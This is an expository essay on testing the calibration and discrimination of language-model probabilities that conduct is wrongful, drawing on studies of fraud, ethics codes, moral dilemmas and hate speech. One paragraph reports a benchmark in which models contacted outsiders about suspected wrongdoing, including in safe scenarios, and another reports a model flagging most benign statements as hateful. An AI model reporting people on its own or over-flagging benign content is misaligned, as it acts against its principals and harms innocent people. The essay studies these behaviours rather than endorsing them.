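# Calibration and Discrimination in a Model's Probability That Conduct Is Wrongful

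## Two questions to ask of a stated probability of wrongdoing

Given an account of what somebody did, a language model can output a probability that the conduct was wrongful. Statisticians have long tested such probabilities in weather forecasting and medicine for two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities and how often the event happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it doesn't. A set of probabilities can have either property without the other, so a model's ratings, such as "90% likely to be wrongful", need to be tested for both.

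Suppose a company has a model read its files. The model comes across a payment to a supplier that nobody in purchasing remembers, and it puts the probability of fraud at 95%. What would make that number right?

Investigating a payment can't show whether 95% was the right probability that it was fraudulent. If auditors find a forged invoice, the payment was fraudulent, but fraud would also have been the more likely outcome at 60% or 99%, so the invoice can't show which of the three figures was right. If they find a real supplier and a real delivery, 95% could still have been right, because about one in twenty payments given that probability should be honest, and this may be one of them. A single case can refute only a probability of 0%, if the payment was fraudulent, or 100%, if it was honest.

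In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, Gopalan and Hu (2025) suppose that each case has a true probability, given everything the judge can observe about it. They point out that nobody ever sees this probability, only the outcome, yes or no. The statistician Philip Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, doubts that the risk of a single event has a settled meaning at all. His example is the risk that a man named Sam will die in the next twelve months. One can look up the death rate among people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits, but the answer depends on which characteristics one picks, and with enough of them Sam is the only person left in the group. The same problem applies to the payment. Fraud has one rate among payments to new suppliers and probably another among payments to new suppliers that the same manager approved on a Sunday, and with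 enough detail the payment is the only member of its class.

Dawid's solution is to test the forecaster against outcomes over many cases, which requires no belief in true probabilities. For the fraud model, this means collecting all the payments it rates at 95%, finding out which were fraudulent, and checking whether the share is close to 95 in 100. Because the test covers many payments, two models can give the same payment very different probabilities and both pass. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may put tomorrow's chance of rain at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, because each number describes a different group of days.

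### Calibration, discrimination and base rate

The *stated probability* is the number between 0 and 1 that a model gives for the conduct being wrongful. It differs from the model's confidence in its verdict. A model that gives 0.05 may be very confident that the conduct was fine. Much of the recent literature on language models, including *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), applies the same two tests to confidence in an answer, so readers have to check which number a result is about. A *wrongful case* is a test case with an agreed label of wrongdoing, and a *benign case* is one with an agreed label of no wrongdoing.

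Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the share of cases at each stated value that are wrongful. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the label, with 1 for wrongful and 0 for benign. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *v* that it uses,

P(*y* = 1 | *p* = *v*) = *v*.

This means that among the cases given a probability of 0.7, seven in ten are wrongful, and likewise for every other value. Dawid also describes a weaker check, which compares only the average forecast with the overall share of events. A model can pass that check while overstating the probability in some cases and understating it in others.

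Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities rank wrongful cases above benign ones. Only the order counts, so halving every probability a model gave would leave its discrimination unchanged, though it would ruin the calibration of a previously calibrated model. This sense is slightly narrower than the one in some popular accounts. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), who ran large forecasting tournaments, described discrimination as skill at giving "much higher probabilities" to things that happen than to things that don't. Under the definition here, any difference is enough, however small, as long as the wrongful cases always get the higher probabilities.

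The third term is the *base rate*, the share of all cases in a given collection or setting that are wrongful. It is a property of the collection rather than the model, and it varies widely. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), counts about 17.06 million fraudulent payments among 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, or roughly one in 6,500. Of the card payments made remotely, for instance over the internet, 0.068% were fraudulent, against 0.003% of the rest. Datasets used to build fraud detectors usually contain a much higher share of fraud, and that share may change over time. In the cryptocurrency data used in *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (Khaleghpour and McKinney, 2026), illicit transactions made up 11.6%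 of the labelled cases in the training period and 4.6% in the later test period.

A judge who knows nothing about an individual case should give the base rate as the probability of wrongdoing. The base rate also affects how bold a stated probability is. A 95% probability of wrongdoing is an extraordinary claim about a card payment drawn at random, but it may be unremarkable for one that auditors have already marked as suspicious.

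### Two hundred cases

A hypothetical example illustrates both calibration and discrimination. A model has judged 200 cases, 100 wrongful and 100 benign, so the base rate of wrongdoing is 0.5. The model gave only three different probabilities.

| Stated probability | Number of cases | Number wrongful | Observed share wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| 0.80 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 50 | 5 | 10% |
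| All cases | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The observed share of wrongful cases rises with the stated probability, from 10% to 20% to 85%. An investigator with time for only 100 files would find 85 of the 100 wrongful cases by opening the ones at 0.95. The ranking is imperfect, since the top group includes 15 benign cases and 15 wrongful ones fall below it, but it is clearly much better than chance.

The numbers are poor as probabilities. If they were accurate, 40 of the 50 cases rated 0.80 would be wrongful, but only 10 (20%) are. At 0.60, 30 would be wrongful, but only 5 are. The error is smaller at 0.95, with 95 expected and 85 found, but the model overstates wrongdoing at every level. The stated values also reveal little about where the real divide falls. A reader would probably take both 0.95 and 0.80 to mean "very likely", yet most cases rated 0.95 are wrongful and most rated 0.80 are innocent.

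### Two extreme judges

The model in the table has a fair amount of one property and little of the other. Two imaginary judges, working through the same 200 cases, illustrate the extreme form of this imbalance.

The first judge gives 0.5 to every case. Half the cases are wrongful, which matches the only value the judge uses, so its calibration is perfect. But its probabilities do not distinguish between cases, so they cannot help an investigator decide which files to open first. Gopalan and Hu observe that a predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated at any base rate. In a collection that resembled European card payments, that average would be about 0.00015.

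Dawid sets a forecaster of this kind beside one with a crystal ball. In a place where it rains on half the days, one forecaster announces 50% every evening, and the other announces 0 or 100% and is always right. Both are calibrated. *Calibeating* (2022) makes a similar comparison and concludes that a calibration score is the wrong instrument for identifying experts, although calibration remains worth having. (The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, does separate the two.)

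We can catch the first judge with calibration alone by testing parts of the collection separately. Dawid points out that if rain falls every second day, we can look only at the odd days, when the forecasts still average 50% but it always rained. The constant judge of the 200 cases fails in the same way once somebody separates the files that contain a forged invoice from those that don't. Gopalan and Hu give a less artificial example, a disease predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong for a small group of patients with a certain medical history. Passing the test over a whole collection is therefore a fairly weak result, because it doesn't show calibration on any particular kind of case within it.

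The second judge gives 0.99 to every wrongful case and 0.98 to every benign one. Every wrongful case gets a higher number than every benign one, so the ranking is perfect. The probabilities are still very poorly calibrated. The 0.99 is nearly right, because all the cases that get it are wrongful, but the judge also rates 100 benign cases as 98% likely to be wrongful.

At Tetlock's class, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described a milder version of this judge, who gives 0.6 to every event that happens and 0.4 to every event that doesn't. In the published transcript, the calibration is "perfect" and the discrimination "miserable", which swaps the two terms as Tetlock had just defined them. The judge discriminates perfectly, because every event that happened got a higher probability than every event that didn't, but is poorly calibrated, because the events given 0.6 all happened and should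 have been given 1. Tetlock then described a different forecaster in reply, whose events at 0.6 happen 60% of the time and whose events at 0.4 happen 40% of the time. That forecaster is calibrated but discriminates only weakly. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same pair of numbers, and an observer can tell them apart only by the outcomes.

A model that ranks cases correctly can also understate the risk. *A clinician’s guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a medical model that predicts a 7% risk for a high-risk patient and 1% for a low-risk patient, when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model gets the order and even the ratio of the two risks right, but a doctor who read "7%" would probably send home a patient who is more likely than not to have the predicted event.

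Few real systems are this extreme, but checking only one property can still mislead. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe two British models of the ten-year risk of heart and circulatory disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. The two were almost level on the usual measure of ranking, with Framingham very slightly ahead, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the customary treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and Framingham 206. Comparing the models on ranking alone would not have shown that Framingham would select almost twice as many men for treatment.

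Both properties matter when a model may decline a task, warn someone or report a suspicion. In *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026), models contacted outsiders in 13.0% of test scenarios with evidence of wrongdoing and 2.8% of matched safe ones. Without discrimination, a model picks the people it reports more or less at random. Calibration determines whether a rule about when to act works as its makers intended. Suppose a company lets its model report any case at 0.80 or above, reasoning that at least four in five of the people it reports will have done something wrong. Applied to the 200 cases, the rule produces 150 reports, of which 55 concern innocent people, including 40 from the group at exactly 0.80. The judge who always gives 0.5 would report nobody and miss all 100 wrongful cases, while the judge with the perfect ranking would report all 200 cases.

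## Deciding what counts as wrongdoing and who labels it

Calibration and discrimination both compare a model's stated probabilities with labels. A rain gauge can show whether a forecast was right, but no instrument measures wrongdoing, so someone has to assign the labels. In the 200-case example, a stricter labeller might have called 120 cases wrongful instead of 100, and the same model would then have seemed to overstate the probability of wrongdoing less.

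Labeling conduct as wrongful takes judgment, even in cases of fraud. An auditor may establish that an invoice is forged, but whether the manager who approved it committed fraud or was only careless depends on a rule and on whoever applies it. A stated probability of 0.7 means something different depending on whether the label is a court's ruling, the decision of an expert applying a written code, the majority view of raters, or the share of raters who condemn the conduct.

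| Source of the label | What 0.7 means if the model is calibrated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A court's finding | In seven of ten such cases, the court finds a violation | Covers only conduct that somebody brought to court |
| An expert ruling under a written code | In seven of ten such cases, the expert finds a breach of the named clause | Leaves out wrongs that the code omits |
| A majority of raters | In seven of ten such cases, more than half of the raters condemn the conduct | Hides the size of the majority |
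| The share of raters | On average, seven in ten raters condemn the conduct | Needs many raters to check a single case |

Court findings are official and come with reasons, and researchers have tested models on those from the European Court of Human Rights. Court findings cover a selective sample, though, because conduct that victims never report, or that the parties settle in private, gets no label. A criminal court also acquits when the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, so an acquittal doesn't establish innocence. Suppose ten defendants face the same thin evidence and seven are guilty. A careful court may acquit all ten. A model that gave each defendant a 0.7 probability of guilt would then look badly calibrated when scored against the verdicts, even though it matched the share who were guilty.

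### Rulings under a written code

A written code narrows the question from whether conduct is wrong to whether it breaches a particular clause. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to fifteen Russian-language codes of professional ethics, for notaries, auditors, physicians and others. Software extracts clauses from each code, generates a work situation for each clause, and writes a request to an AI assistant that conflicts with the clause. It also writes a benign twin, which keeps the situation and changes only the legitimacy of the request. The test contains 3,433 of these pairs, which can also be used to test ranking.

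The conduct being judged is the assistant's answer. A second language model receives the clause, the situation, the request and the answer, and decides whether the answer conflicts with the clause. It returns verdicts rather than probabilities, so the benchmark provides information about labels but doesn't measure calibration.

Specialists checked the judge on 1,860 items, with three rating each item. All three agreed on whether there was a violation in 75% of items, and an adjudicator resolved the disagreements. The judge's verdicts matched the final labels closely, scoring 0.915 on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Pairs of specialists agreed with each other less, scoring 0.731 to 0.840. Anichkov and colleagues expected that difference because an adjudicated label is less noisy than one person's rating, but they acknowledge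 the drawback that a quarter of the ratings on violation went through a single adjudicator.

The rule for settling disagreements affected the base rate. On 660 items from benign requests, the specialists' violation rate was 13.6% using the adjudicator's label, 18.9% using the majority of the three with the adjudicator only breaking ties, and 21.3% counting every individual rating. A model whose stated probabilities averaged 0.136 on these items would match the adjudicator's rate but fall almost eight percentage points below the rate from individual ratings.

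Anichkov and colleagues tested whether the judge's verdicts depend on the clause or only on how bad the answer looks. They took 300 answers that the judge had found in violation and replaced the clause with one from another profession's code. The judge no longer found a violation in 91.3% of cases. The rate was lower, at 68.7%, when the new clause came from the same code, partly because the new clause sometimes applied too (in 9 of 30 pairs that somebody read blind). The verdicts therefore depend on the clause, but they also depend somewhat on two notes, shown to the judge, about how the task was meant to threaten the clause. Removing the notes moved a net 6% of 700 verdicts towards "no violation". The specialists had seen the same notes, which may account for some of their agreement with the judge.

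Labels based on a code cover only the conduct that the code covers. A reader examined 745 clauses and found that a piece of text could breach 155 of them, or about a fifth. Five of the fifteen codes are advisory, and going against advice isn't obviously wrongdoing.

### When raters disagree

Much conduct falls under no code, and the usual way to label it is to ask several people and keep the majority's answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that measuring calibration against such labels is meaningless where people really disagree. They start from the plausible requirement that a model should count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly how human judgements divide. Such a model always gives the highest probability to the majority's answer, so its accuracy against majority labels is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever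 people disagree. A measure that compares confidence with accuracy therefore shows an error, which the model can remove only by overstating how much people agree.

One test of the argument used a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. A hypothetical oracle with access to the votes had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model of the time, scored 0.14, so by this measure it was better calibrated than the oracle even though it had less information about human opinion.

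Suppose that 70% of raters condemn the conduct in each of ten vignettes, and a model gives each a 0.7 probability of being wrongful. Under majority labels, all ten cases are wrongful, so the observed share is 1 and the calibration error is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the label is instead the share of raters who condemn the conduct, the error is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. A model that stated 1.0 for all ten would have an error of 0 against the majority labels and 0.3 against the rater share.

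A defender of majority labels could reasonably reply that anyone who knows that 70% of raters condemn an act also knows how the majority will vote, and should give "the majority condemns this" a probability of 1. On this view, the oracle loses marks because it reports the share of raters who condemn the act when it was asked for the probability that the majority does. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) distinguishes probabilities that express the model's doubt about its own answer from those that express how a population divides. A stated 0.5 might mean that raters split evenly over a white lie, or that the model can't tell whether an invoice is forged. More evidence would reduce the doubt about the invoice but probably not the disagreement over the lie. Baan and colleagues' argument against majority labels seems decisive when the number is meant as a share of opinion, but much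 weaker when it is meant as a forecast of a panel's verdict.

With enough raters, a tester can estimate the share who condemn the conduct in a single vignette, whereas ordinary outcomes don't allow a comparable estimate for a single case. Baan and colleagues use these shares to measure error case by case. For a yes-or-no judgement, their main measure is the distance between the stated probability and the share. This is stricter than calibration in the usual sense. Suppose everybody condemns five of ten vignettes and 40% condemn the other five. The average share is 70%, so a model that states 0.7 throughout is calibrated across the group but is off by 0.3 on every vignette. The grouped check in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares predictions with the average human share in each bin, so it would pass this model.

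The stricter test needs more raters per case. With 100 raters, the standard error of a 70% share is about 5 percentage points, and with five raters it is about 20. A grouped test needs only one randomly chosen rater per case, because chance differences between raters average out over many cases. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found that using one annotation per case adjusted a model's probabilities about as well as using the full set of votes.

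They also show that testing only against majority labels can hide worse calibration against individual raters' answers. In an artificial dataset, raters split 70 to 30 on one of three groups of cases. A standard adjustment fitted to the majority label reduced the calibration error against that label from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against individual raters' answers from 6.26% to 9.64%. For ratings of cyberbullying, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) likewise reports that an adjustment fitted to the full spread of annotators' labels reproduced that spread better than one fitted to the majority.

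*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compares how often people and models choose to break a moral rule, for instance by breaking the law to help someone. In the study, 132 people chose between keeping and breaking a rule in 20 dilemmas. Each person saw one of four versions of each dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version. The researchers put each dilemma to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording and order, and took the proportion of rule-breaking choices as the model's likelihood of breaking the rule. This proportion measures how often a model chooses the act, not its stated probability that the act is wrong.

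Sauter and Schirmer measured agreement by sorting people's and models' answers into "break the rule", "keep it" and "ambiguous". GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people most often, on 13 of the 20 dilemmas, while Claude-3-Haiku, also from 2024, agreed on 9. But GPT-4o-Mini had the worse cross-entropy, 2.80 against 0.76. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows steeply when a model almost never makes a choice that many people make. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that "high agreement does not guarantee superior calibration". Poor calibration came mainly from overconfidence. On 60% of the dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule, but the GPT and Claude 4.5 models' likelihood of breaking it fell in that range on at most 20% of the dilemmas.

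A low penalty doesn't prove good judgement either. Llama-2-7B-Chat had the lowest penalty, 0.74, but agreed with people on only 6 dilemmas. Assuming natural logarithms, assigning 50% to each action would score 0.69, lower than all 22 models. With so few dilemmas and a sample that was 86% European and mostly under 35, the ranking of individual models isn't very reliable, but the gap between agreement and calibration is large enough to take seriously.

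### Errors in the labels

Some labels are wrong because an auditor misread a date or a rater clicked the wrong button. Suppose random errors flip 10% of the labels. A perfect judge gives 1.0 to every wrongful case and 0 to every benign one, but only 90% of the cases at 1.0 are labeled wrongful. The judge therefore appears to be right 90% of the time and overconfident by 0.1. A less confident judge who gave 0.9 to the wrongful cases and 0.1 to the benign ones would appear perfectly calibrated.

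Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give the general formula. Let *m* be the true share of wrongful cases at some stated probability, *a* the chance that a benign case gets a wrongful label, and *b* the chance that a wrongful case gets one. Then

observed share = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × *m*.

If 10% of labels are flipped in each direction, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, and every share moves towards one half. The expected effect in the 200-case example is as follows.

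| Stated probability | True share wrongful | Expected share after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 85% | 78% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 26% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 18% |

The model now looks worse than it is at 0.95 and better than it is at 0.80 and 0.60. Ranking also suffers. If half of all cases are wrongful and we draw one labelled wrongful and one labelled benign, even a perfect judge ranks the one labelled wrongful higher only nine times in ten, counting ties as half.

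Labelling errors make a perfect judge look much worse when wrongdoing is rare. If 100 of 10,000 cases are wrongful and 10% of both wrongful and benign cases are mislabelled, 90 wrongful cases and 990 benign ones end up labelled as wrongful. Only about 8% of those labels are correct, and the perfect judge appears to miss the other 92%.

Collecting more cases doesn't help, because the flips shift the expected share and a larger sample only measures the shifted share more precisely. Majority voting helps if raters err independently, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share. Three independent raters who are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority in 2.8% of cases. If *a* and *b* are known, a tester can solve the formula for *m* and recover 85% from 78%. In one experiment, Hanada and Futami used American census data about income with simulated annotators. Adjusting a model to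 the noisy labels raised its true calibration error from 0.066 to 0.092, while correcting the labels first lowered it to 0.008.

Annotators' error rates are usually unknown. Three or more annotators are enough to estimate them if their mistakes are independent given the true label and each annotator's error rates are the same at every stated probability. I don't expect either condition to hold for wrongdoing, because annotators make most of their mistakes on difficult cases, and those from the same culture tend to make the same mistakes.

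In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) apply a model of this type, which Dawid and Allan Skene devised in 1979, to moral language. Three AI models classified tweets, Reddit comments and news passages by whether each text expressed any of five moral concerns, such as care or fairness. Nearly 700 people provided more than 250,000 annotations for comparison. On average, the AI models missed 19.4% of the moral content, while the human annotators missed 52.7%. But the AI models had a higher false alarm rate, 16.1% compared with 10.1% for the annotators.

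Although all the labels come from people, a statistical model can estimate how often people miss moral content. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights the votes accordingly, so it can overrule a majority. By its estimates, annotators on average flag 47.3% of texts that have moral content and 10.1% of texts that don't. If half of all texts have moral content and one annotator of three flags a text, the flag multiplies the odds of moral content by 0.473/0.101, or about 4.7, and each of the two annotators who don't flag it multiplies them by 0.527/0.899, or about 0.59. This gives odds of 1.6 to 1, a probability of 0.62, whereas a majority vote would record no moral content.

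The 52.7% is therefore a miss rate against an estimated consensus, and the AI model being tested was one of the annotators used to estimate that consensus. An outside expert agreed with the AI on most of a selection of disputed posts. But the result is about detecting moral content of any kind, including praise for loyalty as well as complaints of cheating. The yes-or-no answers also can't be used to test calibration.

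A vote share is also not necessarily the chance that the voters are right. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats this as a separate calibration question, in which answers with 60% of the vote would have to be correct 60% of the time. The votes on the ten vignettes fit two readings equally well. If each rater has a 30% chance of error in either direction, the formula gives *m* = (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3) = 1, and a model should state 1.0 for every vignette. If the dissenting 30% hold a considered view, a model that reports opinion should state 0.7.

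### Whether a moral claim can have a frequency

Correcting a label assumes that a correct one exists. A philosopher might object that moral claims have no frequency for a probability to match. Rain falls on some days and not on others, but if it is wrong to read a colleague's letters for amusement, it is wrong whenever the same facts hold.

The objection about repetition would also rule out the test of the fraud model, which groups different payments and never repeats one. If a model gave a probability of 0.7 to a hundred different moral claims and 70 of them were true, it would be calibrated on those claims, even if each claim was necessarily true or necessarily false. Mathematicians could test their hunches about conjectures in the same way. A more serious difficulty than the lack of repetition is that there is no agreed method for settling moral disputes, as a proof can settle a conjecture.

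Philosophical work on credences, or degrees of belief, measures their accuracy by closeness to the truth rather than by frequencies. A true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* describes accuracy-first epistemology, which tries to derive rules for credences, such as obedience to the axioms of probability, from the aim of accuracy. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports that two of the proposed ways to characterise inaccuracy single out the Brier score, the squared difference between credence and truth value, which forecasters also use. The approach extends to moral credences only if moral claims are true or false. If they express attitudes instead, it is unclear what a credence of 0.7 could be close to. Even if they are true or false, the theory explains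 what accuracy would be but provides no way to observe it.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) try to evaluate models without labels. They call comparisons with human judgement costly and sometimes "metaethically dubious", and point out that a language model can't grade another's moral sensitivity unless we already trust its own. They add irrelevant material to 1,000 vignettes and check whether a model still picks out the same morally relevant features. In the eight models tested, the number of features often changed, but their content stayed similar. This kind of stability is worth testing, but it can't replace calibration, because a model that gives every case a probability of 0.9 is perfectly stable however often the conduct is wrongful.

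The more useful reply to the objection is to ask the model how likely conduct is to be judged wrong under a specified procedure, rather than how likely it is to be wrong. The procedure might be a review by three auditors applying a named clause, or a majority vote of 100 adults drawn at random from one country. The verdict is observable, so the definition of calibration applies to it without any theory of ethics.

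The reply does not account for verdicts that are morally mistaken. American courts in the 1850s convicted people who had helped slaves escape, and a model calibrated to those verdicts would have given high probabilities of guilt to conduct that hardly anyone now condemns. Estimating the probability that conduct is wrong also requires knowing how often the procedure is right. Suppose a model gives condemnation a probability of 0.9, and that 95% of the conduct the procedure condemns is wrong, as is 10% of the conduct it clears. The probability of wrongness is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865. The model's 0.9 can be tested against verdicts, but the 95% and the 10% are moral judgements about the procedure, and two people who disagree about them will draw different conclusions from the same calibrated model. The reply also leaves open which procedure to prefer when a court clears conduct that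 most raters condemn.

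## Getting a usable probability from the model

Once the cases have labels, a tester needs a probability from the model for each one. Language models produce text, so the tester has to choose how to turn their output into a number. The usual options are to ask the model for the probability, read it from the model's internal word probabilities, or repeat the question and count the answers. These methods can give quite different numbers for the same case.

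The simplest method is to describe the conduct in a prompt and ask for the probability that it is wrongful, which the model writes as "0.9" or "90%". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) calls this a verbalized probability and points out that the method works with any model that outputs language. The makers of some commercial models don't disclose the internal probabilities, so the only options for those models are to ask for a probability or to count the model's answers over repeated runs.

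Where those probabilities are available, the tester can skip the written number. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the prompt asks for a one-word verdict, and let *P*("wrongful") and *P*("benign") be the probabilities of the two words at the point where the verdict begins. Then

stated probability = *P*("wrongful") / (*P*("wrongful") + *P*("benign")).

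If "wrongful" has a probability of 0.54 and "benign" 0.06, the result is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.06) = 0.9. The formula ignores the other 0.40, which belongs to different openings, such as "This" or "I". Testers should record this remainder, because the result means little when both probabilities are tiny. A long word may take several tokens, which is one reason to offer lettered options and compare "A" with "B". Safety classifiers, which screen text for harmful content, often get their scores from token probabilities in this way.

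To use counting, the tester might ask the same question 20 times with random sampling switched on. If 18 answers are "wrongful", the stated probability is 0.9. The result is coarse, since 20 answers allow only 21 values, and if the true rate is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the model answers in one word and the prompt never changes, counting only estimates the token ratio and takes more computation than reading it directly. Counting adds more when the model reasons in writing first, because separate runs may reach different verdicts, while the token ratio at the end of a single run will mostly reflect the verdict reached in that run.

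Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used US census data to compare asking a model for a probability with reading its token probabilities. They gave 17 models a description of a person and asked, for example, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The token probabilities ranked people well but were badly calibrated. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, were overconfident, while models without this training overstated the uncertainty. Asking the instruction-tuned models for a number improved calibration substantially but slightly lowered AUC, partly because many people received the same number.

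### Whether token probabilities are beliefs

Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that we should expect this overconfidence. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model has to predict the next toss. Answering "heads" every time is the most accurate policy, so a model trained to answer correctly should give "heads" a token probability close to 1, even if it has an accurate estimate of the coin's bias. Likewise, if 70% of payments of a certain kind are fraudulent, "wrongful" is the best verdict on all of them, so a token ratio near 1 is a sensible policy for answering but a poor estimate of the chance of fraud. Wagner and Abend call the usual reading of such probabilities a "category error".

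Models without instruction tuning have a different problem, because their token probabilities reflect what people write. Wagner and Abend cite the finding that such models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. People also write more about fraudulent payments than about ordinary ones. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend asking the model directly for the probability, so that if the probability is 0.7, the correct answer is "0.7".

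Their argument is a convincing warning against taking the token ratio at face value, but a weaker reason to prefer written numbers in practice, which they concede are often poorly calibrated too. A token ratio can still rank cases well, as it did in the census data, and a tester can compare it with the labels regardless of what it represents inside the model.

### Confidence in the verdict

A tester who has only the model's confidence in its verdict, *c*, must convert it to a probability of wrongdoing. That probability is *c* if the verdict is "wrongful" and 1 − *c* if it is "benign". A "benign" verdict with 0.9 confidence therefore means a 0.1 probability of wrongdoing. A tester who forgets the conversion will record the conduct that the model is most confident is benign as very likely to be wrongful.

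Expected calibration error (ECE) can be measured on the probability of one fixed class, such as "wrongful," or on the model's confidence in whichever class it chose. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), researchers first defined ECE the first way, for two-class problems, and later switched to the second so that it could cover problems with many classes. The second version can hide whether a model errs toward "wrongful" or toward "benign." Suppose two models each judge 100 cases and return 50 "wrongful" and 50 "benign" verdicts, all with a confidence of 0.8.

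| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct "wrongful" verdicts | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct "benign" verdicts | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 80% | 80% |
| Share wrongful at a stated probability of 0.8 | 60% | 100% |
| Share wrongful at a stated probability of 0.2 | 0% | 40% |

Both models are right 80% of the time at a confidence of 0.8, so the calibration error on verdict confidence is zero for both. But model A overstates the probability of wrongdoing by 20 percentage points in both groups and accuses 20 innocent people, while model B understates it by 20 points and clears 20 wrongdoers. The calibration error on the probability of wrongdoing is 0.2 for each model, and the last two rows show whether the model overstates or understates that probability.

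In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) construct a similar example in which the error rises from 0 to 0.4 when they check each predicted class separately. They also found the effect in a real image classifier. For pictures it classified with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.6, average confidence nearly matched accuracy, but the classifier was right about 20% of the time when it predicted one class and about 90% when it predicted another.

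AUC has the same ambiguity. In the table, every verdict has the same confidence, so confidence can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones and its AUC is 0.5. The AUC for separating wrongful from benign cases is 0.86 for both models. In the 200-case example, the two AUCs are equal because every stated probability is above 0.5, which makes every verdict "wrongful".

### Confidence in judgements of hateful text

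*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested all three methods on implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words. The study used three now-outdated models (LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo) and three datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and benign statements. For the counting method, it varied the prompt or the worked examples between runs. These are the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on the difficult Latent Hatred dataset and the easier ToxiGen.

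| Method | AUC, Latent Hatred | ECE, Latent Hatred | AUC, ToxiGen | ECE, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 0.580 | 0.054 | 0.788 | 0.144 |
| Token probability | 0.667 | 0.151 | 0.959 | 0.045 |
| Counting answers | 0.575 | 0.170 | 0.704 | 0.035 |

The AUC here is the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.580 means that GPT-3.5-Turbo's written confidence was a poor guide to which of its verdicts to trust. It doesn't mean that the model could barely recognise hate speech, because this AUC doesn't measure how well the model separates hateful statements from benign ones.

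Asking the model for its confidence has the lowest calibration error on Latent Hatred and the highest on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reversal to the narrow range of the scores. Written confidence mostly stayed around 0.7 to 0.8, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's token probabilities were generally high, whether the dataset was hard or easy. A method therefore looked well calibrated when its usual scores happened to be close to the model's accuracy on that dataset. The prompt may have contributed to the narrow range of written confidence, since it included six worked examples with confidences of 60% to 90%, averaging 73%.

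Some of the models also flagged too many benign statements as hateful. When Mixtral had to choose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", it flagged 99.5% of the hateful statements in Latent Hatred, but its precision was 0.516, which implies that it also flagged about 93% of the benign ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to the mention of sensitive groups and topics, as in a news item about vandals who targeted the home of black women. The study's AUC and ECE would not show that the errors were mostly false positives.

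More recent models can be badly calibrated too. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, including offensiveness and hatefulness. Each model also stated the probability that its rating was within a set distance of the human score, such as 10 points. GPT-5-mini's ratings had similar rank correlations with the human scores for offensive speech (0.670) and hate speech (0.627), but the calibration error of its confidence was 0.077 for offensive speech and 0.780 for hate speech. DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings had a higher rank correlation for hate speech than for offensive speech (0.750 against 0.538), but its calibration error was about twice as large for hate speech (0.574 against 0.277).

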